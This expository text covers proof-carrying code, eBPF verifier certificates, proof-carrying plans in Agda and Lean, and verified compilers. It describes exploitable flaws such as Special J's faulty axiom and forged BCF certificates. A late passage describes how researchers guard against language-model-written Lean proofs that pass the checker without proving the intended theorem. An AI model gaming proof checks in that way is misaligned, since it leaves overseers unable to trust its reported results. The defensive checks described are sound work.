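Suppose an attacker intercepts the table program and deletes line 5, so that the program writes to the data word regardless of the tag. The kernel's generator then produces the unconditional requirement wr(r0 + 8). The enclosed proof does not establish this, and no other proof can, because the precondition permits the write only when the tag is not zero. Altering the proof does not help either, because the altered proof either fails to check or proves a different formula.

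But if the attacker changes line 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the condition stays the same, because it does not include the value being stored. The original proof still passes the check, and the kernel runs the altered program. Necula and Lee call such files "completely tamper-proof", in the sense that any change is either detected or harmless. Harmless here means only that the code still obeys the policy. The altered program would still give the wrong result to a process that wanted its data word to go up by 1.

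A digital signature, by contrast, would reveal the change on line 4, but it otherwise shows only where the code came from, and a trusted company can sign an unsafe program.

Under the 2019 distinction between intrinsic and external verification, proof-carrying code has features of both. It resembles intrinsic verification because the proof travels with the code and is about the same machine code that runs, with no translator in between, which is not true of the Agda plans. It resembles external verification because a separate checker on the recipient's machine decides whether to accept the code, which would run just as well without the proof. Necula and Lee reserved "intrinsically safe" for the Modula-3 filters, whose safety anyone who trusts the language can confirm from its typing rules, though the recipient also has to trust the compiler.

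### A faulty axiom in Special J

Proof-carrying code does not require the recipient to trust the producer, the producer's compiler or the prover. The trusted computing base still includes the condition generator, the axioms, the proof checker and the description of the processor. The proof checker is only five pages of C, but the other trusted parts grew quickly once the method had to handle a full programming language.

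Cedilla Systems' Special J compiler turned Java programs into x86 machine code with proofs. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* describes how its generator scanned each machine instruction and emitted safety conditions according to a supplied set of axioms and rules. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) gives the generator's size as 23,000 lines of C. An error in it could lead the producer to prove, and the recipient to check, the wrong formula.

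League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, reported that one of Special J's axioms was faulty and that nobody had noticed for more than three years. The axiom concerned method calls. To run `x.toString()`, compiled Java code follows a pointer from the object x to a table of methods, looks up `toString`, and calls it with x as its argument. The argument has to be the object the method came from. Special J's types recorded a method's class but not its object, so code could take the method from x and pass it a different object, y, of the same declared class.

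League's example shows how to exploit this. Object x belongs to a subclass that stores a pointer to an array, and its `toString` writes to that array. Object y belongs to another subclass, which has a plain integer in the same position. When x's method receives y, it treats that integer, which the attacker chose, as a pointer. Even a perfect proof checker would have accepted a proof that such a program is safe, because every step would have followed from the axioms.

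### Proofs without a condition generator

Appel's answer was foundational proof-carrying code, which has no condition generator or built-in typing rules. The trusted part defines, in ordinary higher-order logic, what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. A load instruction leads to a next state only if its address is readable. A program is a list of numbers in memory, and it is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer must prove this safety property directly. The producer can still use typing rules but must prove each one as a lemma, and Special J's faulty axiom would have failed at that point.

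In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) investigated how small the trusted part could be. They counted 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines in various Java virtual machines, 36,000 in Special J, and 2,668 in their own checker. They also cite an estimate that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, Special J would have about twelve security bugs and the new checker about one, though bugs are not distributed that evenly.

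Of the 2,668 lines, 803 are C, of which 167 check types and 428 parse text. The program uses no libraries and makes only two kinds of system call. The other 1,865 lines state the theorem to be proved, and 1,465 of them describe the Sparc processor's instructions. Somebody still has to read the theorem's statement, since "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". Omitting an instruction from the description is safe, because the policy then treats it as illegal.

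The producer does far more work in exchange. Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* project ran from 1999 to 2005, according to its page, and most of the research listed there went into proving that typing rules for machine code are sound.

Those rules came from typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett, David Walker and others developed in the late 1990s. The compiler keeps type annotations down to assembly language, so the recipient can check a program's safety by type-checking it, without a separate proof. This approach is closer to intrinsic verification, but the recipient has to trust the typing rules, the type checker and the assembler that produces the machine code. The Princeton project used a typed assembly language to generate its proofs, and proved the language's rules sound for real Sparc code.

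### Linux checks without a proof

Linux's eBPF system, whose name comes from the Berkeley Packet Filter, lets users load small programs into the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. The kernel's eBPF verifier analyses a program's bytecode, a portable instruction format, and tries to establish that the program uses memory safely and terminates. Unlike in proof-carrying code, the producer supplies no proof. The kernel then compiles the accepted bytecode to machine code, so this compiler is also part of the trusted computing base.

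The verifier follows each path through the program and records mainly each register's range of possible values and which of its bits are known. It does not record relationships between registers, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first has length *s*, between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *s* and can be up to 800 − *s* bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier stores the second piece's start and length each as "0 to 800", adds them to get "0 to 1,600", and rejects the program.

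When the eBPF verifier rejects correct code, programmers have to rewrite it until the verifier accepts it, with little help from the error messages. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), the verifier may report an error far from the place where it lost the information it needed. When a tool pointed a language model to that place, the model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs on its first attempt, up from 22.

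The verifier can also be unsound. If it computed "0 to 800" for a value that could reach 900, it would accept a program that writes past the end of the buffer. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found that nobody had comprehensively verified the verifier, which is large and changes with every kernel release. Researchers have verified some parts. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code for tracking values into logical formulas and automatically checks whether that code is sound. Its developers ran it on 16 kernel versions, and it has since helped fix unsound operations. Kernel developers now run it in their routine tests.

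### Handing Linux a proof

In *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), Hao Sun and Zhendong Su reintroduced proofs for the cases the verifier cannot settle, using a system called the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). Sun (2025) proposed BCF to Linux developers in the patch series *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*.

When the verifier is about to reject a program, BCF goes back over the relevant instructions and records exactly what they compute. For the buffer example, this gives a formula that describes the feared error:

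0 ≤ *s* ≤ 800 and *s* + (800 − *s*) > 800.

If no value of *s* satisfies the formula, the access is safe. The kernel pauses and sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where a solver called cvc5 looks for a proof that it has no solution. The kernel checks the proof and resumes its analysis. In this case the proof has 33 steps, and the crucial one cancels *s* against −*s*.

Sun reports that BCF got 403 of 512 previously rejected programs accepted. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and even the largest took less than about three seconds to check. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code and the kernel's proof checker about 5,000, so BCF requires much less trusted code than putting a solver in the kernel would. But BCF still adds to Linux's current trusted computing base, because the kernel relies on the verifier for everything the proofs don't cover,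 and now also on the proof checker and the code that constructs the formula.

Sun argued that the proof checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier, because its 50 rules are independent of one another and mostly straightforward. Cai and colleagues then tried to prove the checker correct and found 13 bugs. In some steps, the checker accepted any equation without checking it, and these made up 7.2% of the steps in the certificates for BCF's own benchmark programs.

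Another bug was in a rule that compares two products without multiplying them. It replaces *y* × *a* < *x* × *a* with the claim that *y* and *x* differ, *a* is not zero, and *y* < *x* exactly when *a* > 0. This is correct for ordinary integers, but can fail when computer arithmetic wraps around. For example, with 8-bit numbers *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0, so the original comparison is true. The replacement is false, because *a* > 0 but *y* is not less than *x*. The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction.

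Cai and colleagues used this error to build a 13-step certificate that "refutes" every formula, including one that is always true. They also loaded forged certificates into a kernel running BCF, and the kernel accepted them. An attacker could use such a forgery to get an unsafe program past a safety check. The danger was limited in practice because Sun's patches were a request for comments and enabled BCF only for privileged users. League had reported the same problem in Special J 24 years earlier, where a bad rule in the trusted part also made a worthless proof valid.

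### A verified checker in the kernel

Cai and colleagues built Keel to replace BCF's proof checker. They wrote a checker in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. They then wrote a C version and proved that it matches the Lean one, uses memory safely, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Each rewrite rule is a table entry with its own proof, and trying to prove the multiplication rule exposed the error. Keel's version of the rule adds a condition that excludes products that wrap around.

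Kernels with BCF and kernels with Keel accepted the same 1,226 of 1,588 compiled eBPF files and rejected the other 362, so the unchecked steps had apparently not let any unsafe program through in this collection. Keel was 1.3 times faster overall. The proof that the C code matches the Lean checker is 52,398 lines long. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs and the program, and Lean checked the results.

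The trusted computing base still includes the C compiler, the program that prints the C code, the descriptions of C and of the kernel's functions, and the eBPF verifier. The verifier matters most here because it constructs the formula. If it leaves out an instruction that affects the result, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong formula. Appel warned of the same problem with condition generators.

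Proof-Carrying BPF, an earlier system by Cai and Nagarakatte, has the compiler generate the proofs in advance and store them in the program file, which is closer to the 1996 design. *VEP* (2025) has programmers annotate their C code, verifies it outside the kernel, and uses a small proof checker to examine the bytecode. According to Cai and colleagues, an earlier attempt to supply general-purpose proofs ended after the proofs turned out to be very large. A proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) would instead restrict certificates to a small language designed for eBPF.

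### Code sent between agents

Necula and Lee suggested in 1996 that one software agent might define a language and send other agents code written in it. The sender would propose a safety policy, and the recipient would accept it only after checking that it implied some basic notion of safety. Agent Communications Vault's *Proof-Carrying Code*, a page of notes on agent communication, also discusses the scheme and points out that a recipient can change its policy without changing the proof checker, and that policies can cover resource use and information flow as well as memory.

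One advantage of proof-carrying code for AI agents is that the recipient does not need to know which model wrote the code, or whether that model was competent or honest. Proving memory safety would not be enough, however, because a memory-safe program can still send a customer database to the wrong address. A policy against that has to define which data are private and what each of the agent's tools does with them. In Appel and colleagues' checker, the description of a single processor took up more than half of the trusted lines. Tools such as email accounts would probably be harder to describe, because their behavior is usually documented less precisely than a processor's.

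## Proof-carrying plans in Agda

Necula and Lee's packet filters carried proofs that they would not access forbidden memory. Schwaab and colleagues applied the idea to plans, with the more ambitious aim of proving that a plan reaches its goal. An ordinary planner still finds the plan, and in 2019 they used an online PDDL editor for this. They added typing rules, written in Agda, under which a plan has a certain type only if it works.

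### Signed facts and two rules

The type of a plan is a pair of states, one before the plan and one after it. A *state* is a list of facts with signs. `onTable a`⁺ means a is on the table, `onTable a`⁻ means it is not, and a fact missing from the list may be true or false. A *world* is a plain list of true facts, and any fact missing from it is false.

A world fits a state if it contains every fact marked plus and no fact marked minus. The world in which the hand is empty and nothing else is true fits the state [`handEmpty`⁺, `onTable a`⁻], and so does the world in which b is also on the table. The definition in the 2019 paper has "not in" where it needs "in", so no world fits this state if the definition is read literally. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick printed it correctly a year later.

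Each action also has a type, *M* ⇝ *N*, in which *M* lists its preconditions and *N* its effects. Two operations fit these small states into larger ones:

- Subtyping, *M*′ <: *M*, means that every signed fact in *M*′ also appears in *M*. Picking up b requires three facts and the starting state has seven, so an action must be able to start from a state that contains more than it needs. (The 2020 paper writes the symbol the other way round.)
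- Override, *M* ⊔ *N*, strikes out every entry in *M* about a fact that *N* mentions and then adds *N*. Everything else in *M* stays as it was.

Two rules then give types to whole plans, relative to a domain Γ that lists the actions:

- Halt: if *M*′ <: *M*, then `halt` has type *M* ⇝ *M*′.
- Seq: suppose that Γ gives the action α the type *M*₁′ ⇝ *M*₂, that *M*₁′ <: *M*₁, and that the rest of the plan, *f*, has type *M*₁ ⊔ *M*₂ ⇝ *M*₃. Then α; *f* has type *M*₁ ⇝ *M*₃.

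A plan may end once the current state contains the goal. It may start with an action if the current state contains the action's preconditions and the rest of the plan works from the updated state.

### Typing the four-action plan

The plan that puts b on c and then a on b needs Seq four times and Halt once. In this table, `onTable` a⁺ b⁻ c⁺ is short for three separate entries.

| Rule | Entries it needs | State afterwards |
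|---|---|---|
| (start) | | `handEmpty`⁺; `onTable` a⁺ b⁺ c⁺; `clear` a⁺ b⁺ c⁺ |
| Seq, `pickup_from_table b` | `handEmpty`⁺, `onTable b`⁺, `clear b`⁺ | `handEmpty`⁻; `holding` b⁺; `onTable` a⁺ b⁻ c⁺; `clear` a⁺ b⁺ c⁺ |
| Seq, `putdown_on_stack b c` | `holding b`⁺, `clear c`⁺ | `handEmpty`⁺; `holding` b⁻; `on b c`⁺; `onTable` a⁺ b⁻ c⁺; `clear` a⁺ b⁺ c⁻ |
| Seq, `pickup_from_table a` | `handEmpty`⁺, `onTable a`⁺, `clear a`⁺ | `handEmpty`⁻; `holding` a⁺ b⁻; `on b c`⁺; `onTable` a⁻ b⁻ c⁺; `clear` a⁺ b⁺ c⁻ |
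| Seq, `putdown_on_stack a b` | `holding a`⁺, `clear b`⁺ | `handEmpty`⁺; `holding` a⁻ b⁻; `on a b`⁺; `on b c`⁺; `onTable` a⁻ b⁻ c⁺; `clear` a⁺ b⁻ c⁻ |
| Halt | `on a b`⁺, `on b c`⁺ | `on a b`⁺; `on b c`⁺ |

The state before Halt has eleven entries, and Halt discards the nine that are not in the goal. If the plan picked up `a` straight after `b`, Seq would need `handEmpty`⁺ from a state that contains `handEmpty`⁻, so no derivation would exist.

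So far this is the same replay that VAL performs, except that the rules also record which facts are false. That record can be incomplete because the starting state lists only positive facts. If an action required `on a b` to be false, Seq would reject it at the start, even though PDDL treats unlisted facts as false. A user would have to add the negative entry by hand.

### What soundness promises a robot

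To run a plan, Agda needs an *action handler*, a function σ that takes an action and a world and returns the next world. Running `halt` returns the world unchanged. Running α; *f* applies σ to α and the current world, then runs *f* on the result.

A handler is *well-formed* if it does what the domain describes. More exactly, take any action α with type *M*′ ⇝ *N*, any state *M* with *M*′ <: *M*, and any world *w* that fits *M*. Then σ(α, *w*) must fit *M* ⊔ *N*. The soundness theorem reads:

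If *f* has type *P* ⇝ *Q*, the world *w* satisfies *P*, and σ is well-formed, then running *f* from *w* with σ ends in a world that satisfies *Q*.

The proof has one case for each of the two rules. In the Halt case, the current world fits a state that contains the goal. In the Seq case, well-formedness guarantees that the next world fits the updated state, and the same argument then covers the rest of the plan.

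Schwaab and colleagues supply a *canonical* handler, which adds the positive effects to the list of true facts and removes the negative ones. Under this handler, the four-action plan ends with the same true facts as VAL's replay.

On a real robot, the arm takes the place of the handler. Well-formedness then means that whenever b is clear and on the table and the hand is empty, `pickup_from_table b` ends with b in the hand and every other recorded fact unchanged. An arm that sometimes drops b or knocks over a neighbouring tower does not meet this condition. The theorem has no weaker version for an arm that works 99% of the time, because the handler is a function and always returns the same result for the same action and world. Engineers can test the arm, but Agda cannot prove anything about it. Writing down the whole assumption about the hardware in one definition is still useful.

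### An action that makes a fact both true and false

In an appendix, Schwaab and colleagues report a flaw they found in their own rules. Their example domain has one fact, `handEmpty`, and one action, `naughty`, with no preconditions and two effects, `handEmpty`⁻ and `handEmpty`⁺. The plan "`naughty`; `halt`" type-checks for the goal "the hand is empty and the hand is not empty". Override adds both effects to the state, so both parts of the goal are there when Halt checks for them.

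The override formula printed in the paper gives a different answer here. It applies the effects one at a time, so the second entry would remove the first, while the Agda listing keeps both. The two versions agree when the effects are consistent, which is presumably why nobody noticed the difference.

The `naughty` action causes a worse problem than an impossible goal. To prove that the canonical handler is well-formed, Schwaab and colleagues had to assume, as an axiom in Agda, that no state contains the same fact with both signs. The effects of `naughty` contradict this axiom, so Agda can derive falsehood, and from falsehood any statement, including that any plan reaches any goal. The plan need not use `naughty`, as long as the action is in the domain. A derivation that uses only Halt and Seq would not use the contradiction, but a program that searches for any proof the type checker will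 accept might well find it.

Dropping the axiom removes the contradiction, but the soundness theorem still gives no guarantee for this domain. The theorem remains true, since its proof does not use the axiom, but it applies only to well-formed handlers. This domain has none, because no world can both contain and lack `handEmpty`. Schwaab and colleagues concluded that any practical system must enforce consistency, either with extra checks or by representing a state as a partial function from facts to true or false, which can give each fact only one value.

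### The 2020 resource logic

Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick built the check into the rules. In their logic, a state is *valid* if no fact occurs in it twice, and every rule works only with valid states. They also replaced the separate actions for each block with general ones such as `pickup_from_table x`, to which a domain can attach constraints such as *x* ≠ *y*. There are now five rules:

| Rule | Use |
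|---|---|
| ApplyAction | takes an action from the domain and fills in its objects, if the constraints hold |
| Composition | joins two plans, if the first one's final state contains everything the second needs |
| Frame | adds an unaffected fact to an action's before-state and after-state |
| Weakening | adds facts to a plan's starting state |
| Shrink | drops facts from a plan's final state |

The frame rule does what override did before. If α takes *P* to *Q*, and the fact *A* appears in neither *P* nor *Q*, then α also takes *P* with *A* to *Q* with *A*, whether *A* has a plus or a minus. For example, the rule lets us derive that *b* stays on the table from the bare description of picking up *a*.

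Early AI researchers described the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. The frame rule in separation logic, a method for reasoning about programs that modify memory, is named after this problem. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick brought the rule back to planning.

In separation logic the frame rule applies to whole programs, but here it applies only to single actions, because the start and end states of a longer plan can omit changes made in between. Suppose one action requires `clear a`, makes it false and makes `clear b` true, and a second action makes `clear a` true again. Once the final state drops `clear b`, the combined plan seems to start and end with `clear a` and never involve b. The frame rule could then add `clear b`⁻ to both states, giving a proof that b is still not clear, although the first action made it clear.

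The requirement that states be valid is meant to catch contradictions like this one from logistics. The action `move v x y` makes "*v* is at *x*" false and "*v* is at *y*" true. If a planner fills in the same place twice and moves a car from the museum to the museum, the car is then both at the museum and not at the museum. According to Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, PDDL's specification does not fix the order in which effects apply, so some planners conclude that the car is there and others that it is not. In their logic, the resulting state is not valid, so the plan fails to type-check, and the type error shows where it fails.

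Here a sensible action produces `naughty` again. The repair is a little stricter than necessary because the definition of validity, read literally, also forbids listing a fact twice with the *same* sign, as the museum move does with "the museum is a location". An action that mentioned two places and did nothing contradictory to them would fail in the same way.

Translating PDDL into the logic also caused trouble. `pickup_from_stack` requires the top block to be clear but does not list this among its effects, because the action doesn't change it. When the effects are read as the state after the action, that fact is missing, and the frame rule cannot restore it because the precondition already mentions it. Many good plans therefore failed to type-check until the researchers had their tool copy such facts into the after-state. As a result, Agda checks an edited version of the original domain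 model, and anyone who relies on the result has to trust the script that edited it.

### Ten seconds for ten actions

That Lisp script also generates the proofs. It replays the plan, notes which facts each action leaves unchanged, and writes the derivation to an Agda file, which Agda then type-checks. Agda would reject the file if the proof steps contained a mistake, but a dropped precondition could go unnoticed.

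Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick ran the tool on one plan from each of four standard domains, using a desktop computer:

| Domain | Type-checking the proof (s) | Writing it (s) | Actions in plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mprime | 42.02 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Logistics | 28.86 | 0.07 | 24 |
| Satellite | 15.66 | 0.03 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 10.33 | 0.03 | 10 |

They attribute the slow step to the script, which applies the frame rule to every fact outside an action's preconditions, whether or not anything later in the plan depends on that fact. In the Logistics proof, 838 of the 887 rule applications are frame rules, and in the Mprime proof, 865 of 888 are. They say that without the redundant ones, a proof grows in proportion to the length of the plan, and they intended to write an algorithm that frames only the facts needed later.

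The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Mprime and Logistics proofs are almost the same length, yet Mprime took 46% longer to check. Some rule applications must therefore take longer to check than others, perhaps because each frame rule requires a proof that a fact is absent from a list, which takes longer for longer lists. Four plans from four domains also cannot show how checking time grows with plan length.

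The validator verified in Isabelle took roughly a thousandth of the time Agda did to check a logistics plan, though the two timings used different plans and machines. Its developers proved it correct once, so checking a new plan only requires running the validator on it. In the Agda system, each plan has its own proof, which the type checker must check in full.

Running a plan is fast by comparison. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick compiled the Blocksworld, Logistics and Satellite plans, and each ran in 0.02 seconds. That time covers only the calculation of the final list of facts, since no robot carries out the actions.

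### An energy budget in the type

If Agda only replayed plans, it would be a slow validator. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick argue that dependent types can also express requirements that go beyond the plan's own preconditions, and their example is a robot with limited energy. They change the type of the action handler to

∀ {n} → Action → World × Energy (suc n) → World × Energy n,

where `suc n` is *n* + 1. For every number *n*, the handler takes an action and a world with *n* + 1 units of energy, and returns a world with *n* units. Zero is not one more than any natural number, so code that calls the handler with no energy left does not compile.

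The type does not constrain how the world changes, so a handler that spent one unit of energy without moving any blocks would have the same type. Anyone can also create a new `Energy 100` value, so a careless programmer could write an execution function that refills the robot's energy between actions.

*Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) develops the example with three taxis and three passengers. The plan has three actions: taxi 3 takes person 3 from location 3 to location 1, taxi 1 drives empty to location 2, and taxi 3 takes person 1 from location 1 to location 3. With three units of fuel, the plan runs to the end. With two units, the program still compiles and runs the first two actions, then returns an error containing the failed action and the current world, in which person 1 is still waiting at location 1.

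So the type guarantees only that the execution function tests for fuel before each action, not that there is enough fuel for the whole plan. A stricter type could require as many units of fuel as the plan has actions, but Hill and colleagues check at run time because a diversion for roadworks can use up fuel that nobody could have predicted during planning. Subtracting exactly one unit for every action is a simplification, and they suggest that a realistic system would measure the fuel level instead.

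The second example concerns gender bias in how a taxi company assigns paid trips to drivers. For each action, the handler requires evidence that the running totals are fair, that there have been too few trips to judge, or that the action is not a paid trip. With three drivers, one of them a woman, and a margin of 10, women must get at least 30% of trips once the total reaches 30. If the test fails, the error includes a proof that the assignment was unfair. The three-action plan above has only two paid trips, so it passes without a comparison of shares.

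Hill and colleagues call requirements like these "extrinsic" properties, which the planner cannot or should not consider during its search. Some cannot be stated in PDDL, some depend on data that arrive later, and some hold for nearly every plan, so checking them afterwards takes less work. "Intrinsic" properties here are those in the actions' preconditions. VAL checks intrinsic properties in this sense, although in the 2019 terminology it does so externally.

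### What exactly is intrinsic

The 2019 claim is correct in that the plan Agda runs is the same object the theorem is about. But the function that executes the plan does not require the derivation, so a plan can also run without one. The same is true of the extrinsically typed version of Plutus Core, a language for blockchain programs, whose terms can run before anyone has type-checked them, according to Intersect's documentation.

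A small change would have closed the gap. A derivation built with Seq and Halt already contains every action in order, along with the evidence for each. If the executing function took a derivation as its input instead of a bare plan, it could run only proven plans. However, a planner's output would then not count as a program until somebody had supplied the evidence.

The 2021 version includes one strictly intrinsic check. The action `drive` accepts only a taxi and two locations, which are Agda types, so a plan that passes a person to `drive` instead of a taxi fails to compile, even if no one has stated a theorem about the plan.

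### What a recipient could recheck

Unlike Necula and Lee's files, a binary compiled from Agda contains no proof that its recipient could check, although Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick write that their binary files can go straight onto robots "with the advantage of carrying the correctness proof". The function that executes the plan does not use the derivation, so compiling it with a plan that nobody had proved correct would produce a binary that looks no different.

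Running the program and looking at the result is a poor test for the recipient, because the canonical handler does not check preconditions. The faulty plan that picks up b and then a would therefore pass.

A recipient with the Agda source could rerun the type checker, recompile the program and compare the two binaries, but would still have to trust the compiler. If they had the PDDL files, they could replay the plan in any validator. Replaying is hard to improve on for a fixed list of actions, because the plan itself serves as the certificate.

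Reading the derivation is even less useful. To show that `clear b` holds at the start, the 2019 proof contains the term `there (there (here refl))`, which means that the fact is third in the list. Checking this term confirms only the fact's position, and the Logistics plan has 887 rule applications to read.

A failed derivation is more informative. Agda lets users leave holes in a proof and displays what each hole still requires. For the faulty plan, the hole would require `handEmpty`⁺ in a list that contains `handEmpty`⁻, and anyone who knows Blocksworld could work out what went wrong from that. In 2020 the researchers planned to have their tool produce incomplete proofs for this purpose.

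### From Agda to Lean

The 2021 paper also simplified the typing rules. A plan now starts from a world instead of a state with signs, so unlisted facts count as false, as in PDDL, and actions can again require a fact to be false. A function called `solver` produces the derivation when it can, so it is in effect a plan validator written in Agda that returns a proof for each plan it accepts.

But the simpler rules no longer require states to be valid, and the museum problem returns. In the printed code, `drive` adds the taxi at its destination and then removes it from its origin. If a plan drives taxi 1 from location 1 to location 1, the action type-checks but leaves the taxi with no location.

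Hill and colleagues also reconsidered how people would use such a system. Regulations for autonomous cars restrict which programming languages manufacturers may use, which may rule out code compiled from Agda. They think the most promising use is in simulation. The plan is run in Agda first, then an unverified controller carries it out while being monitored for any departure from the simulated result. Agda is then an external tool, much like the model checkers that the 2019 paper contrasted with its own approach, and the guarantee depends on somebody noticing the departure in time.

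Hill's (2023) Heriot-Watt University thesis, *Planning problems as types, plans as programs*, continued the project in Agda, adding several automated rule systems for validating plans and enriched constraints on top of them. Work since then has taken a larger step, from single plans to programs that produce plans. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a Lean function that takes any problem from a domain and returns a plan. The model must then prove that the plan is valid and reaches the goal for *every* problem that meets stated conditions. A validator could not establish this by replaying the plans, because there are infinitely many of them.

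In the Spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate where nuts need tightening. Each spanner works only once, so the function has him pick up every spanner he passes and use a different one for each nut. The model produced accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains, and the whole process took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. For seven domains, it wrote the proof in one piece and revised it after errors. For the other six, it replied that a complete proof was too complex to give at once, so the researchers had it write an outline and fill in the lemmas one by one. This worked for all but Transport, whose function still solved every easy and medium test problem from the 2023 competition.

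As in the Agda work of 2019, the plan and the proof are separate, and the function that runs a plan applies each action whether or not its preconditions hold. Objects are plain numbers, so the preconditions, not Lean's types, have to stop a plan from walking a spanner to the gate. The researchers require that no action description adds and deletes the same fact, but `walk` from *x* to *y* passes this test because *x* and *y* are different variables. If both turn out to be the same place, the addition overrides the deletion in the Lean code, and the man stays where he is. Two systems with type-checked proofs therefore give opposite answers to the museum question.

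A language model now writes the proofs, so the researchers also guard against proofs that pass without establishing the intended result. They reject code that redefines notation, compare the theorem word for word with the intended one, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and rebuild the finished file from scratch for Lean's standalone checker. The axiom check would have flagged the 2019 consistency assumption.

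No such test applies to the conditions on the problems, which a person has to supply. In Spanner, one condition is that there are at least as many spanners as nuts. If the person leaves it out, no proof exists, because some of the problems have no solution. If they add a condition that real problems do not meet, Lean still accepts the proof, but the proof does not apply to those problems.

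## Verified compilers and translation validation

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. Ubuntu Linux 8.04 came with a version of the C compiler GCC that mistranslated this function:

```
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) opens with a function, `foo`, that should return 0 because 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled version returned 1. Anyone can prove from the source that `foo` returns 0, but the proof does not apply to the compiled program. The robot binaries of Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick have the same weakness, because a Haskell compiler translates the plan after Agda has checked it.

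### What a compiler has to preserve

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. To define correctness, he writes S for the source program, C for the compiled code, and S ⇓ B to mean that S can run with behaviour B. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops, runs forever, or "goes wrong", for example by reading outside an array.

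It would be too strict to demand that S and C have exactly the same behaviours. C's rules leave some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and a compiler may settle on one. Optimisation can also remove an error. If S divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may drop the division, and C then runs without a problem. Leroy therefore asks for this:

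S safe ⇒ (for every B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B),

where "S safe" means that S cannot go wrong. If the source is safe, everything the compiled code does is something the source could have done.

This is enough to make a proof about the source apply to the binary. If a proof shows that S is safe and that all its behaviours meet a specification, then C meets the specification too, because every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S. But if S can go wrong, the compiler may produce anything. Behaviours also don't include running time, so the compiled code may be very slow.

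CompCert's own theorem has a form that is easier to prove: if S has a behaviour B that does not go wrong, then C also has B. The two forms are equivalent for programs whose behaviour depends only on their inputs, because S and C then have exactly one behaviour each.

### One optimisation and three remedies

From here on, S ≈ C means that C preserves the behaviour of S. In this example, `a` is an array of ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, and the compiler works out a multiplication in advance:

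| Line | Source (S) | Compiled (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i := 2` | `i := 2` |
| 2 | `k := i * 3` | `k := 6` |
| 3 | `print a[k]` | `print a[k]` |

This optimisation is called constant propagation. Leroy compares three ways of making sure that a compiler's output is correct.

A *verified compiler* comes with one proof that covers all programs:

for all S and C, Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ S ≈ C.

Comp(S) is either OK(C) or an error message. Constant propagation relies on an analysis that produces claims such as "`i` is 2 at line 2". The proof must show that these claims are true in every run of every program. It follows that replacing `i * 3` with 6 does not change `k`, and that S and C, run side by side, hold the same values after each line. Loops are the hard part, because `i` might be 2 on the first pass and 5 on the next. This program has no loops, but the proof must still cover them. Once the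 proof is finished, nobody needs to check individual outputs.

*Translation validation* leaves the compiler unproved and compares each output with its source. A validator might run both programs with symbols in place of unknown values. After line 2, `k` is 2 × 3 in S and 6 in C. These are equal, so both programs print `a[6]`, whatever it contains. A validator is itself verified if it comes with a proof that

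for all S and C, Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C.

No program can decide in every case whether S ≈ C, so a sound validator has to reject some correct translations.

A *certifying compiler* returns C with a proof that C meets some specification, usually memory safety. Code that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, and Special J was a compiler that produced it. In the example, the proof would show that `k` is 6 at line 3 and that 6 lies between 0 and 9. The recipient can check the proof without S.

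Now suppose a bug makes the compiler calculate 2 × 3 as 5. Nobody could have proved this compiler correct. A sound validator would reject the output, because `a[5]` and `a[6]` may differ. But the certifying compiler could still prove memory safety, since 5 also lies between 0 and 9, and the recipient would accept a program that prints the wrong element. A specification that required `a[6]` would expose the bug, but somebody would have to write one for each program, whereas a verified compiler or a validator uses the source itself as the specification.

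*Credible compilation*, which Martin Rinard proposed in 1999, is a form of translation validation in which the compiler gives the checker a certificate with facts such as "`i` is 2 at line 2" and "`k` has the same value in both programs". The checker confirms these facts line by line instead of having to discover them itself.

### Why the compiler itself can stay unverified

An unverified compiler with a verified validator gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. Leroy shows this by combining the two into a new compiler, Comp′:

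1. Run Comp on S. If it reports an error, report an error.
2. If it returns C, run Validate(S, C).
3. If the answer is true, return C. Otherwise, report an error.

Comp′ returns C only if Validate(S, C) is true, and the validator's theorem then gives S ≈ C. Comp′ therefore fits the definition of a verified compiler. The argument uses no facts about Comp, so Comp could be badly written or come from a language model.

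The guarantee covers only the code that Comp′ returns. A compiler that reports an error for every program also fits the definition, so a bad Comp or a validator that rejects correct code can make Comp′ useless without making it incorrect. If the validator rejects an optimisation, the compiler can simply keep the unoptimised code.

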